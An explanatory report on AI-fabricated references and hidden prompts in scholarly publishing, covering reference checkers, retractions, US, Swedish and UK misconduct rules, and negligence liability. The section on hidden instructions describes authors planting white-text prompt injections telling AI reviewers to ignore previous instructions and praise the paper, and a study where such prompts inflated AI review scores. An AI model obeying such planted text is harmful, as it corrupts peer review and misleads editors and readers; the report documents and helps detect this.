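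Reviewers can't reasonably be expected to do much better by hand. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote about four reviews each. If every paper had 50 references and each took a minute to look up, that would add three and a half hours to an unpaid job, and about four people would look up each reference, which a program needs to do only once. The NeurIPS organisers pointed out that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, and Resnik holds the same view, but that affects what to do about such papers after publication, not whether to look for the errors beforehand.

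### Automated reference checks

Reference checkers search indexes such as Crossref and PubMed for each reference in a manuscript, and flag those with no match, or a poor one, for a person to examine. Some leading journals already had such tools by the time of the *Lancet* audit, and Topaz and his colleagues want all publishers to run them before peer review, 李 and 梅 report. They also want papers to carry a marker of reference integrity, and databases of research integrity problems to record fabricated references as a separate category.

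Researchers seem to welcome AI for routine editorial tasks more than for most other uses. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies from 2,944 astronomers, about a tenth of those invited. Most supported using AI for tasks such as checking references and figures, but they firmly opposed letting it make decisions by itself.

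Checkers differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. In Badalova and Mayr's test, the more cautious of the two programs described earlier flagged 20 of 71 good references. At that rate, a flawless paper with 50 references would get about 14 flags, and a journal with 1,000 such submissions a year would have to examine 14,000. Editors would soon stop reading the reports. The system behind the *Lancet* audit raised about one false flag per 270,000 references, or about one every five years for the same journal. One reason, according to Retraction Watch, is that Topaz's team used AI to distinguish invented titles from those an author had abbreviated informally, a step at which simpler programs often fail.

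But the *Lancet* system achieved this partly by skipping every reference without a PubMed ID, and many of the fabrications are probably among those. A journal has to choose between missing fakes and bothering honest authors, especially those who cite regional journals, old books and other sources that the indexes cover badly. It should therefore ask the authors about a flagged reference and never reject the paper automatically.

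Journals should run the program again on the accepted version. At *Disability Studies Quarterly*, the author added the false citations after the first round of review, so a check of the original submission would have missed them. Authors could also run the program themselves before they submit. The *Journal of Data Science* has a style and formatting checker for authors to run, so the journal doesn't have to send a confidential manuscript to anyone.

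### Whether gatekeepers share the blame

Many journals charge authors thousands of dollars to publish a paper. Some critics think a publisher that takes this money is partly to blame if it prints fabricated references, because it could have checked every reference by machine. In *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026), Zeynep Arsel, a professor of marketing at Concordia University in Montreal, blames reviewers for not reading the papers they are assigned, authors for trying to game a ruthless system, and publishers for handing critical steps such as final copyediting to machines.

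In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) objects to remedies that target only authors. He was responding to an editorial in *Learning, Media and Technology*, whose editors expect more than 2,000 submissions this year. He accuses the editors of punching down at individuals instead of criticising the publishing industry and the pressure to publish that it profits from.

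Another argument for this side comes from the astronomers' survey, in which many respondents noted that preprints already spread results quickly and for free, so journals should concentrate on certifying them. If a journal charges for certification, a reference list that nobody checked is a defect in what it sells.

Defenders of the traditional view answer that peer review never guaranteed a paper's accuracy. Reviewers work from the manuscript and have to assume that the authors are honest. Bauchner holds authors alone responsible for fabricated references. Authors may also check less carefully if they expect the journal to catch mistakes.

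The argument about incentives is a good one, but it applies only to some kinds of checking. Authors would learn to rely on a publisher that quietly repaired false references. They have more reason to be careful if the publisher sends the manuscript back and demands an explanation, or rejects it, as Taylor & Francis usually does in serious cases. Blaming the publisher for failing to check also doesn't reduce the blame on an author who submits an invented reference.

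Publishers should answer for their own omissions, and how serious those are depends on what they knew. In 2022, few would have blamed a publisher for failing to screen for citations to papers that do not exist. Since the *Lancet* audit appeared in May 2026, publishers have known that the problem is common and that software can find much of it. They have the least excuse when someone reports a specific paper and they don't correct it, whether or not a court would hold them liable.

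Reviewers are less to blame than editors or publishers, unless the journal asked them to check references. Atito, one of the reviewers who found the NeurIPS prompts, thinks that people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure". A reviewer who uploads the manuscript to a chatbot and signs its answer is more to blame, because reviewers promise to keep manuscripts confidential and to use their own judgement.

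### An editorial by the journal's own editors

The usual division of labour no longer holds when editors write for their own journal. The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* editorial on attacks on academic freedom, which had at least nine faulty references, appeared in May 2026 under the names of the journal's two co-editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch reported in September that some of the references credited real scholars with articles they had not written, and others attached real journal titles to the wrong people. The text also had numerous citation errors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, was already investigating when the report came out.

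The publisher asked the three authors for more details so it could verify the references. Their replies did not resolve its concerns, and on 12 November it retracted the editorial, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). Nobody has established that AI produced the errors.

The editors could not explain how the references had got there, and under COPE's guidelines that was reason enough for the publisher to act without knowing. Researchers normally rely on an editor to ask such questions, but here the editors had to answer them, so only the publisher was left with the authority to act. It did so about two months after the errors became public, which compares well with Springer Nature's handling of the *DARU* paper.

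Taylor & Francis could have avoided the episode. Journals seldom send their own editorials to outside reviewers, and an editor who approves their own work does not provide an independent check. Publishers should have someone independent handle every article by a journal's editors, and run the same reference check on editorials as on other articles.

### Instructions hidden from human readers

Authors have also hidden instructions in papers to get good reviews. In July 2025, reporters found 17 preprints on arXiv, from 14 institutions, with hidden prompts for AI tools to assess them positively. The prompts work only if a reviewer gives the file to a language model, which reads white or microscopic text like any other text. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Jones that this is a prompt injection attack, in which someone adds text to a model's input to subvert its purpose.

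In October 2026, such a prompt turned up in a published article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, another Taylor & Francis journal. The five authors were at Northeast Forestry University in China. The text was a command for an AI system to ignore its previous instructions, write a positive review at once and mention nothing negative. Arsel pointed it out on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation.

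Taylor & Francis had retracted the paper by 19 November for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The authors admitted to the publisher that they had added the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that they put it in the data availability statement, in white, one-point type. Typesetting presumably turned the prompt into ordinary, visible text.

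The authors are plainly to blame for the prompt, and there is no public evidence that a reviewer used AI or that the prompt affected the decision. But the prompt got past everyone who handled the paper between revision and publication. Nick Brown, a researcher known for finding errors in papers, found one with little effort in a different paper, a preprint on the server SSRN. He searched the PDF for the word "Ignore" and zoomed in on a tiny text box, coloured to match the graph behind it, that asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review". The box was missing from the journal version, he told Retraction Watch (*‘Give this paper a good review’*, 2026). A publisher could run the same search on every submission and revision.

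Tomorrow's Publisher describes an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* in which researchers had three AI systems review simulated medical manuscripts. Hidden instructions raised the quality scores from all three, and in some conditions the share of recommendations to accept rose from zero to nearly 100%. The systems also became worse at finding scientific flaws. Giving the models stricter instructions did not reliably prevent these effects.

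A contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* (2026) defended hidden prompts as a sting operation, not misconduct, that affects only reviewers who are not doing their job. That description fits ICML's trap, which asked the model for harmless phrases that revealed its use and left the verdict alone, but it does not fit the prompts from authors. An author who wanted to expose a lazy reviewer could do what ICML did and tell the editor. Asking for praise rewards the author for the reviewer's breach, and it also corrupts reviews at journals and conferences that allow reviewers to consult AI. Retraction Watch noted in September that guidelines in South Korea now ban hidden prompts.

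### A manipulated review that nobody has explained

The *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which belongs to the BMJ Group, has the most to explain about its own process. In September 2025 it published the high-school student's sole-authored paper, which argued that biased algorithms worsen inequality in health care. The journal retracted the paper in May 2026, citing evidence of manipulated peer review as well as the unverified references, which would have justified retraction on their own.

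Manipulation of this kind usually means that a reviewer was not who the editor thought. For example, some journals invite authors to suggest reviewers, and a dishonest author or an agency can supply an email address they control. The journal has not disclosed what happened here or who was responsible, so nobody outside it can say whether the student knew.

There may be good reasons for withholding names, especially with a school pupil involved. The journal could still state how the manipulation worked, whether it has checked other papers the same reviewers handled, and what it has changed. The student has lost the paper, but readers can't tell whether the weakness that let it through still exists.

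## Deciding whether it was research misconduct

A journal can retract a paper without deciding whether its authors did anything wrong. A university that investigates a researcher for misconduct has to decide exactly that. If the US Public Health Service (PHS), which includes NIH, paid for the research, the university must use the test in a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the regulation in 2024, and HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* made the new requirements applicable from 1 January 2026. The test has four parts:

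1. The researcher committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research.
2. This was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
3. The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
4. The evidence makes all of this more likely than not.

A misconduct charge fails unless the university establishes every part of it. HHS's Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has issued guidance on honest error (September 2025), state of mind (May 2026) and generative AI (August 2026). None of it is binding, and the AI guidance creates no separate offence of AI misconduct, as the consulting firm Ankura points out in *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*.

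### Whether an invented reference is fabricated data

Under the federal definition, fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means taking someone else's ideas, results or words without giving credit.

AI tools can easily be involved in all three. If a chatbot fills the gaps in a spreadsheet and the author reports the new values as measurements, the paper contains made-up data. Some tools, such as smartphone cameras that retouch pictures automatically, alter data without the user noticing. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, which summarises ORI's August guidance for the university's staff, gives that example and warns that undisclosed AI processing of data may be evidence of fabrication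 or falsification.

An invented reference fits these definitions less well. It isn't plagiarism, because it doesn't withhold credit from a real work. It is made up, but a reference is not usually data or a result.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that publishing references invented by AI is sometimes misconduct. Both used to think it never was. They start from a US government definition of research data as the recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate research findings. Most references are not data in this sense, because they give credit, supply background or justify a method. But a review article draws its findings from the papers it cites. Suppose a review of a drug's side effects reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, and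 a chatbot invented all five. The authors have reported evidence that does not exist, much as if they had made up five patients. The same applies to a bibliometric study, which measures patterns in the literature, such as the average number of authors per paper.

ORI took nearly the same position in August. According to the University of Arizona's summary, a hallucinated reference may not meet the regulation's definition of fabricated data, but it can be the subject of a misconduct allegation when the references are themselves data, as in a literature review.

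NIH and ORI staff had been less careful in May. They listed presenting nonexistent AI-generated references "overtly as real, which could constitute data fabrication", as NIH put it, among the situations they may consider misconduct. Taken alone, that wording could cover a false reference in any paper. A university would do better to follow the August guidance, which addresses the point directly and fits the regulation's definition.

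A practical way to apply the distinction is to delete the reference and see whether any reported finding changes. Deleting an invented survey from the opening paragraph of the blood-pressure trial report leaves its results the same, but deleting the five invented articles from the review of side effects removes the reaction it reported. Narrative reviews, in which an expert surveys a field without counting anything, are harder to judge. A conclusion such as "most studies find a benefit" may depend on a dozen papers, and removing an invented one might or might not undermine it.

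Resnik and Hosseini expect the objection that they are stretching a definition written more than two decades ago. They reply that they are applying its existing rationale to a new technology. They also address the objection that universities would be overwhelmed with allegations, replying that nobody has to audit the old literature and that only references serving as data would count.

Resnik and Hosseini's argument has a consequence that they do not accept. They classify the misuse of a real paper as poor scholarship, never misconduct. But if the cited papers are a review's data, a review that reverses a real paper's result has changed data, which the regulation describes as falsification. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications, about half of them serious. Very few of those inaccuracies would be misconduct, but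 that is because the writers misread or misremembered their sources, not because misrepresenting a real paper can never be falsification.

### Accepted practice

Misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community. In *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018), a case about falsely labelled images in brain-injury research, Christian Kreipke argued that he had followed the practices of his university, Wayne State. But the HHS administrative law judge defined the community as everyone who applies for and receives PHS grants. The revised regulation uses a similar definition and also includes funding agencies' policies and commonly accepted professional codes among the accepted practices.

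So a researcher cannot rely on the habits of one laboratory, and probably not on habits common everywhere. Many of the authors Xu and colleagues surveyed paste in references unchecked, but the main codes tell authors to verify them, and few researchers would defend the habit as good practice. The size of the departure depends on the circumstances. Skipping the check on one late addition to a list of 50 is a lapse, while submitting a whole list that nobody has checked is a significant departure by most people's standards.

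Breaking one journal's rule does not settle whether an error was research misconduct. An author who uses AI to format references and then checks every one breaks JAMA's rule, but does something that other large publishers allow. Disclosing the use of AI does not clear the author either, because a disclosed use can still depart from accepted practice. ORI does not require universities to have their own policies on generative AI, but it thinks such policies may help committees decide these cases.

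### When ignoring a well-known risk becomes recklessness

Part 93 did not define recklessness before the revision. A reader commenting on a 2018 Retraction Watch report, *After years of court battles, former Wayne State researcher barred*, complained that integrity officers debated the word endlessly and were reluctant to base a finding on it. The regulation now defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

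ORI's *State of Mind* (2026) lists three things a committee needs evidence of to find recklessness: the researcher proposed, performed, reviewed or reported research, knew of the risk, and acted with indifference to it. A departure from accepted practice is not enough by itself. A researcher who should have taken more care was not reckless unless they knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances".

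Under ORI's guidance, the committee has to show that the researcher under investigation knew that generative AI can invent things, although it can infer that from the circumstances. Resnik and Hosseini, who wrote two months before ORI issued the guidance, think that anyone who uses these tools without checking the output is reckless, because the risk is well known. But a particular researcher may not have known about it.

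If an editor had already caught an invented reference in one of the author's papers, and the author then submitted another AI-generated list without looking at it, the author plainly knew of the risk and ignored it. Emails in which the author jokes about chatbots making up papers would be nearly as strong evidence of this. A signed declaration that the author has verified all AI output is weaker evidence, since it shows that the journal warned the author but not that the author understood the reason. The standing notice on most chatbots that they can make mistakes is weaker still, because people stop reading a warning they see every day.

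The date also matters. A biologist who first tried a chatbot in early 2023 could plausibly have thought that it looked things up, but that is much harder to believe of someone who submitted a paper in late 2026. Retraction Watch reported that by May 2026 hallucinated references were drawing much attention from misconduct investigators, among others.

Maxim Topaz, who missed an invented reference despite several rounds of checking, would not be reckless under this test. If he had skipped the checks, his expertise would have counted against him, while a colleague who had never heard of the problem could skip them and avoid a misconduct finding.

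Researchers who don't know that AI tools can invent references can't be indifferent to that danger, and a misconduct finding is a heavy penalty for ignorance. The main drawback of excusing them is that it gives researchers a reason not to learn about the tools they use. Universities can largely remove that reason by sending every researcher a short notice about invented references and recording who has read it. Anyone who then submits an unchecked list will have trouble claiming they didn't know.

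An author who looks for the references, finds that they do not exist and submits them anyway acts knowingly. ORI does not let a committee find the same conduct both reckless and knowing, so the committee has to choose one.

ORI's signs of deliberate misconduct work less well for AI-generated references than for doctored images. Those signs include falsifications that all support one hypothesis, and a number or pattern of falsifications that could not have arisen by accident. But a chatbot asked for papers in support of a claim will usually invent papers that support it, so the pattern is weak evidence of the author's intentions. Resnik and Hosseini mention a paper in an ethics journal in which 19 of 29 references were hallucinated. Altering 19 microscope images would take many deliberate steps, but an author can paste in 19 invented references from a single chatbot answer. The invented references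 are good evidence that nobody checked them, but not of intent to deceive.

Resnik and Hosseini know of only a few misconduct cases that rested on recklessness alone. Invented references could make such cases more common, because careless use of a chatbot produces false statements, which careless use of a microscope seldom does.

### Who has to prove an honest error

The university has to prove misconduct, and the researcher has to prove any affirmative defence, meaning a reason that would defeat the charge even if the university's evidence held up. In *Kreipke*, the judge treated honest error as such a defence. But he also noted that the regulation's drafters wanted committees to consider evidence of honest error earlier, when deciding whether the university has proved intent, knowledge or recklessness.

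An author may say she believed her chatbot was copying references from PubMed, and show a chat in which she asked it to do so. If the committee thinks it equally likely that she knew of the risk and that she did not, it cannot find her reckless, because the university must show that recklessness is more likely than not. Once a university has proved recklessness, a defence of honest error can do little. The judge in *Kreipke* held that honest error did not rebut the proof of recklessness.

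In practice, the researcher's main task is to give a believable account of what happened. Under ORI's *Honest Error* (2025), a university must consider any evidence of honest error, whoever provides it, but it need not disprove honest error when there is no evidence of it. If a generative AI tool changes research data, however, the researcher bears the burden of proving that this was an honest error, according to the University of Arizona's summary.

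A researcher who has kept the chat log and the original file can meet that burden far more easily. Losing a log is not misconduct in itself. But under Part 93, knowingly destroying records, including a chat history, after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct. So is refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have.

ORI recommends that committees check whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern, which means looking through the respondent's other papers and grant applications. They should also ask whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake in the same situation, and whether the respondent explained how it happened and took reasonable steps to correct the record. For invented references, this is fairly quick, because a program can screen ten years of an author's reference lists in an afternoon and someone can check the flagged entries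 by hand.

Many of these cases could end early. A university first assesses whether an allegation warrants an inquiry. The inquiry should take no more than 90 days, and the university goes on to a full investigation only if the allegation may have substance. HHS had proposed to stop universities from accepting honest error at the inquiry stage, but dropped this after commenters said it would burden universities and researchers unfairly. A university can now close a case at that stage if an author has one invented reference and a credible explanation.

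### Supervisors, students and tools

The person who answers for false material did not always produce it. Kreipke was an assistant professor at Wayne State. A former graduate student from his laboratory complained about him in February 2011. The university found misconduct that November and dismissed him in 2012. ORI later charged him with 64 uses of falsified images in grant applications, papers, posters and a book.

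Most of the charges the judge upheld concerned labels. For example, the same image of a western blot, a test that shows proteins as dark bands, was labeled in one grant application as tissue from one brain region before an injury, and in two others as tissue from a different region after an injury. The judge could tell without an expert that at least one of the labels was false.

Kreipke blamed honest error and testified that a colleague had written the label for one image. The former student who had complained about him told the university's investigators that everyone in the laboratory had access to its computers. The judge still found that Kreipke had "recklessly caused or permitted" 23 instances of misconduct by using the images without proper care and with indifference to the risk that they were false. He recommended barring Kreipke from federal contracts and grants for five years, half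 the period ORI had asked for, and Retraction Watch reported that the government did so.

The word "permitted" means that a researcher, such as the head of a laboratory, can commit misconduct with an image that someone else prepared. But the judge held Kreipke responsible only for grant applications on which he was the principal investigator and for papers and posters on which he was the first author. The judge refused to infer responsibility for colleagues' applications and chapters that contained the same images.

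If a committee applied that limit to the paper on Hong Kong's fertility, it would look first to the doctoral student who was first author, not to the supervising professor. That would be perverse if the professor knew that students were collecting literature with a chatbot and never asked whether anyone had checked it. Under ORI's 2026 guidance, a committee could find such a professor reckless, provided that he also reported the research as an author, but not merely because a good supervisor would have asked. The judge in *Kreipke* put more weight on the lack of proper care, so the case might be harder to win today.

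The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most areas of US science outside medicine, includes the use of AI in its definition of research misconduct. A December 2025 policy notice applies both to people who fabricate, falsify or plagiarise by themselves and to those who do it with the help of someone else, an organisation or a tool such as an AI system. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* explain that the definition applies to proposing and performing research that NSF funds, reviewing proposals and reporting results.

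Under NSF's addition, an author cannot escape a finding of fabrication by saying that Copilot, a paper mill or an assistant made up the data. Part 93 has no such wording, but it hardly needs it after *Kreipke*, and Resnik and Hosseini assume that a researcher who reports something a chatbot made up has committed fabrication. The addition does not make the author guilty whenever the tool errs, since the government-wide policy behind NSF's definition still requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. It also does not make a reference count as data.

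### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Sweden leaves these decisions to a national committee instead of the researcher's employer. Its 2019 law also covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and requires a serious departure from good research practice. But the departure must be intentional or grossly negligent, and gross negligence can include carelessness so serious that the researcher's awareness of the danger does not matter. An author who did not know that AI tools can invent references could avoid a misconduct finding in the United States but might still face one in Sweden.

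This year the Swedish committee received allegations of such references in *The AI Paradox*, a book by Virginia Dignum of Umeå University. Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said that she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch. The committee dismissed the case. If she was right about the mistakes, the outcome would probably have been the same in any country. A reference with a wrong year or a garbled title still refers to a real work, and Resnik and Hosseini put such errors in a separate category that never amounts to misconduct. Swedish researchers therefore cannot infer from the dismissal how the committee would treat a list of papers that do not exist.

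The United Kingdom has a broader definition. The 2019 Concordat to Support Research Integrity, an agreement among funders, universities and government, defines fabrication to include making up any aspect of research, including its documentation. It also lists misrepresentation and failure to meet professional obligations as forms of misconduct. An invented reference therefore fits the British definition much more clearly than the American one, whether or not it serves as data. The Concordat also excludes honest error, but it gives universities, which investigate, more room to decide how careless a researcher has to be to commit misconduct.

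The British approach avoids the awkward result that the same unchecked list could be misconduct in a review article but not in a research paper. But researchers can't easily predict what a university will count as misconduct, and a label with very serious consequences may be applied to small failings. The American definition is narrow partly because a finding can bar someone from federal money for years. That seems a good reason to keep it narrow, as long as journals and universities deal with careless authors in other ways.

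### Testing the PNAS commentary

Suppose NIH money had supported the PNAS commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, its two authors worked at an American university, and someone reported them in 2026. The committee would have the authors' admission that they did not check the references Copilot had made from PubMed IDs.

A charge of fabrication would probably fail. The commentary reported no findings of its own, so deleting a false reference would change no result. A determined accuser could argue that a commentary resembles a short review, because its argument also depends on the literature. But if the authors' PubMed IDs were correct, Copilot replaced the names of real papers with invented ones. This looks more like falsification than fabrication, because it made correct information false. It still would not count as falsification unless the references were data.

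The AI-generated figure would not change the answer if it was only an illustration. Using it broke the journal's rules, but a drawing that nobody presents as an observation is not data. Presenting an AI-generated picture as a microscope image of brain tissue would clearly be fabrication.

The committee would find it easier to decide whether the conduct departed from accepted practice. PNAS required authors to verify AI output, and submitting a list of mostly false entries without looking at it falls far short of what the profession accepts.

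The authors' state of mind would be the hardest to establish. Reference managers have converted PubMed IDs reliably for years, and the authors might honestly have assumed that Copilot did so too. That would be careless, but not reckless under ORI's guidance. The committee would want to see the chat, ask whether either author had come across invented references before, and find out what they understood when they accepted the journal's rule on verification. If one of them had already caught Copilot making up a paper, the committee would find recklessness. Their openness about the tool would help them, because ORI wants committees to consider how a respondent explains an error.

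The same authors could have made the same mistake in a systematic review that pooled the results of a dozen trials. They would presumably have taken their numbers from the real trials, so the results might be correct even though the references were not. A committee would have to decide whether the false references were data or only labels for the data, which ORI's guidance does not make clear. If a chatbot had supplied the trials as well, both the references and the results would be invented, and a finding of misconduct would depend only on what the authors knew.

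### Breaking other rules

A researcher who is cleared under Part 93 may still have broken other rules, such as NIH's grant conditions. If NIH discovers after an award that a researcher used AI improperly in the application, it can refer the matter to ORI and at the same time disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. Ankura warns against treating every breach of a university's AI policy as research misconduct.

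Dartmouth College treated the two questions separately in the case of its provost, Santiago Schnell. In September 2026 its president asked five people, including a former provost and the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid, to review Schnell's use of AI in at least 30 pieces of writing published since he became provost in July 2025. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had used AI to alter his writing meaningfully, breaking at least one publication's rules. It also found that he had failed to disclose his use of AI to a national newspaper that required disclosure, and had not been forthcoming when asked about it.

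The committee concluded that Schnell had fallen short of Dartmouth's code of ethical conduct, its academic honour principle and its medical school's policy on professionalism. It reached these findings without using AI detectors. It was not following the college's procedures for complaints under those policies, and it recommended no disciplinary action.

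## Claims by harmed readers against authors and publishers

A misconduct finding can end a researcher's career, but people harmed by the error have to sue to get any money. No lawsuit over an AI-assisted error in a scholarly article appears to have become public by early December 2026, though a privately settled claim might never become public. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about books, newspapers and company accounts.

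Suppose a medical journal publishes a review article on treating rheumatoid arthritis. The author had a chatbot draft the table of doses and did not check it. The table lists a correct amount of methotrexate, 15 milligrams, but as a daily dose. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week. A family doctor who seldom uses the drug follows the table, and ten days later the patient is in hospital with bone marrow failure. She survives with permanent kidney damage.

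A harmed reader would normally sue in negligence. She must prove that each person she sues owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage.

### Why the doctor comes first

The patient's lawyer would start with the doctor, who clearly owes the patient a duty of care. That duty covers information as well as treatment, according to *Common law duties of prescribers*, an Australian guide. Breach would also be easy to prove, because a competent doctor would check the official prescribing information for an unfamiliar drug, and methotrexate's gives the weekly schedule and warns against daily use.

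Doctors also confuse daily and weekly doses without using AI. *Weekly for daily*, a case file from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, describes a GP who wrote "daily" instead of "weekly" on a methotrexate prescription. The hospital contacted him ten days later, and he admitted the error.

The doctor also knows things about the patient that no author can know. Pharmacy Times (2008) described a hospital doctor who asked a pharmacist for the dose of colchicine, a gout drug, without mentioning the patient's other illnesses, including a kidney condition. A review's author knows nothing about the patient, so the doctor has to decide whether a published dose is suitable.

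The doctor's fault does not automatically clear everyone else, however. *Illegible prescriptions* (Magrath, 1988) analyses *Prendergast v Sam & Dee*, an English case in which a pharmacist misread a doctor's handwriting and dispensed the wrong drug. Earlier courts had held only the pharmacist liable in such cases, but this one also held the doctor liable, for a quarter of the damages. HCN's *Dosing Error Goes Unrecognized Leading to Serious Patient Harm* describes an American case in which a nurse practitioner doubled the recommended dose of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, and a pharmacist filled the prescription twice without questioning it. The patient won $40 million, and the pharmacist was 2% liable, a share of $800,000.

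Like the doctor with bad handwriting, the review's author misled another professional through careless writing. But the doctor was treating the patient, and the author had no relationship with her, so the claim against the author depends mainly on whether the author owed her a duty of care.

### Whether the author owed the patient a duty

American lawyers would look first at the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, which many state courts follow. It has two rules on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on.

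Under Section 311, a person who negligently gives someone false information is liable for physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably acts on it. This covers harm to the recipient and to third parties whom the speaker should expect the action to endanger. Section 552 covers financial loss and is much narrower. It applies to people who supply information in the course of their business or profession to guide others in business transactions. Only those the supplier meant to guide or knew the information would reach can recover, and only for the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

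The patient's claim fits section 311 quite well. The author gave false information to doctors, and anyone who writes a dosing table should expect an error in it to endanger patients. A hospital that lost money by relying on the table to buy too much methotrexate would have to sue under section 552, and would probably fail because the author was not trying to guide its purchases.

Section 311 still leaves her with two difficulties. First, the doctor's reliance on the table must have been reasonable, so evidence that the doctor was careless to trust it weakens her claim against the author. Her claim would be strongest if the drug were so new or rare that the review was the best guidance available. Second, courts have not decided how far the rule applies to information published to the whole world. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a federal judge in Maryland wrote that an author's liability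 for errors in a book was "not firmly defined", and thought it would depend on the nature of the publication, its intended audience, causation and how foreseeable the damage was. On those factors, a dosing table for doctors is about as strong a basis for a claim as any published text.

English law developed its limits on liability for careless statements in cases about financial loss. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), bankers carelessly vouched for a customer, and a business that extended credit relying on the reference lost money when the customer defaulted. A disclaimer protected the bankers, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that a careless statement could create liability for such a loss.

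The House of Lords set limits on liability for careless statements in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity and then taken it over. It claimed to have relied on Fidelity's published accounts, which it said the auditors, Touche Ross, had checked carelessly. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, even if these claims were true. Lord Bridge explained that in the earlier successful cases, the defendant had known that the statement would reach the claimant, and for what purpose. He considered a statement in "more or less general circulation" entirely different, because strangers might use it for purposes its maker had no reason to expect. Holding its maker responsible to all of them would create, in an American judge's phrase, "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

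A journal article is in general circulation, and English judges have considered the liability of scientific authors. In *Candler v Crane Christmas and Co* (1950), a Court of Appeal judge imagined a mapmaker who carelessly leaves out a reef, so that the liner *Queen Mary* runs onto it. The judge warned that people would think twice before making maps if the mapmaker had to pay for the ship. Lord Justice Denning dissented because he believed careless accountants should be liable. But even he thought scientists were not liable to their readers for careless statements in published work, since they write to inform and have no particular transaction in mind.

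The patient's best reply is that whoever writes a dosing table has a particular transaction in mind, a doctor prescribing that drug. Denning left open whether an accountant might be liable for accounts prepared to guide a specific class of people in a specific class of transactions, but thought he might be. Lord Bridge quoted that passage with approval. The patient could add that *Caparo* concerned financial loss, and that English courts are readier to find a duty in cases of bodily injury. An English court could accept this, but it would be extending the law, and she would have to pay lawyers without knowing whether she would win.

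### Breach, causation and damage

If the author owed a duty, breach would be the easiest part to prove. Looking up the dose in the prescribing information takes a few minutes, and the main publication codes require authors to check what an AI tool produces.

An author could not avoid liability by blaming the chatbot. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on harm from AI (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It concluded that English law could mostly handle such harm without special legislation (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The law firm Shoosmiths, in *New tech, old law*, took an earlier draft to mean that professional firms would probably be liable for substandard advice even when AI made the error. The statement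 does not bind courts, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out, and authors, unlike professional advisers, do not have clients. But its reasoning on breach would apply equally to authors.

Not knowing that chatbots invent things can defeat a misconduct charge under the US federal rules, but it would be a poor defence in negligence, where the test is what a reasonable author would have known. An author could therefore owe damages for an unchecked table that was not misconduct. An author who checked every dose but missed a wrong one, as Topaz once missed a reference, would have a much better defence.

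To prove causation, the patient must show that the doctor read the table and would otherwise have prescribed the drug weekly. A note in her medical record or a saved copy of the article would help. If the doctor instead got the dose from another chatbot whose source is unknown, the patient might be unable to prove a link to this article.

Most claims over fabricated references would fail on causation. If a paper's table gave the right dose but cited an invented study for it, the patient would still have received the right dose. An invented reference can injure someone only if a doctor relies on it to do something that real evidence would not support.

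Kidney damage clearly counts as damage, but distress or wasted time usually does not. In *Guay v. Sun Publishing* (1953), a woman sued a newspaper over the shock of reading a false report. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected her claim, and some judges relied on the lack of evidence that the shock had made her physically ill.

### Why publishers have seldom had to pay

A publisher is a more attractive defendant than an author because it usually has more money, but American courts have consistently protected publishers. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under California law. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Putnam had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher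 and distributed them in the United States without writing or editing anything.

The court ruled for Putnam. It first rejected strict liability, reasoning that product liability law covers tangible things such as tires and insecticides, while a book's contents are ideas and expression. It also reasoned that liability without fault could deter people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs proposed limiting the rule to books that teach dangerous activities, but the court thought that line impossible to draw. They also pointed out that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the mushroom book is like a book on how to use a compass.

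The negligence claim failed because Putnam had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. The court found nothing in a publisher's role to suggest such a duty, and noted that the First Amendment's free-speech values weighed against creating one. It also refused to require a warning label, since Putnam would have had to analyse the book's factual contents in detail to know what to warn about.

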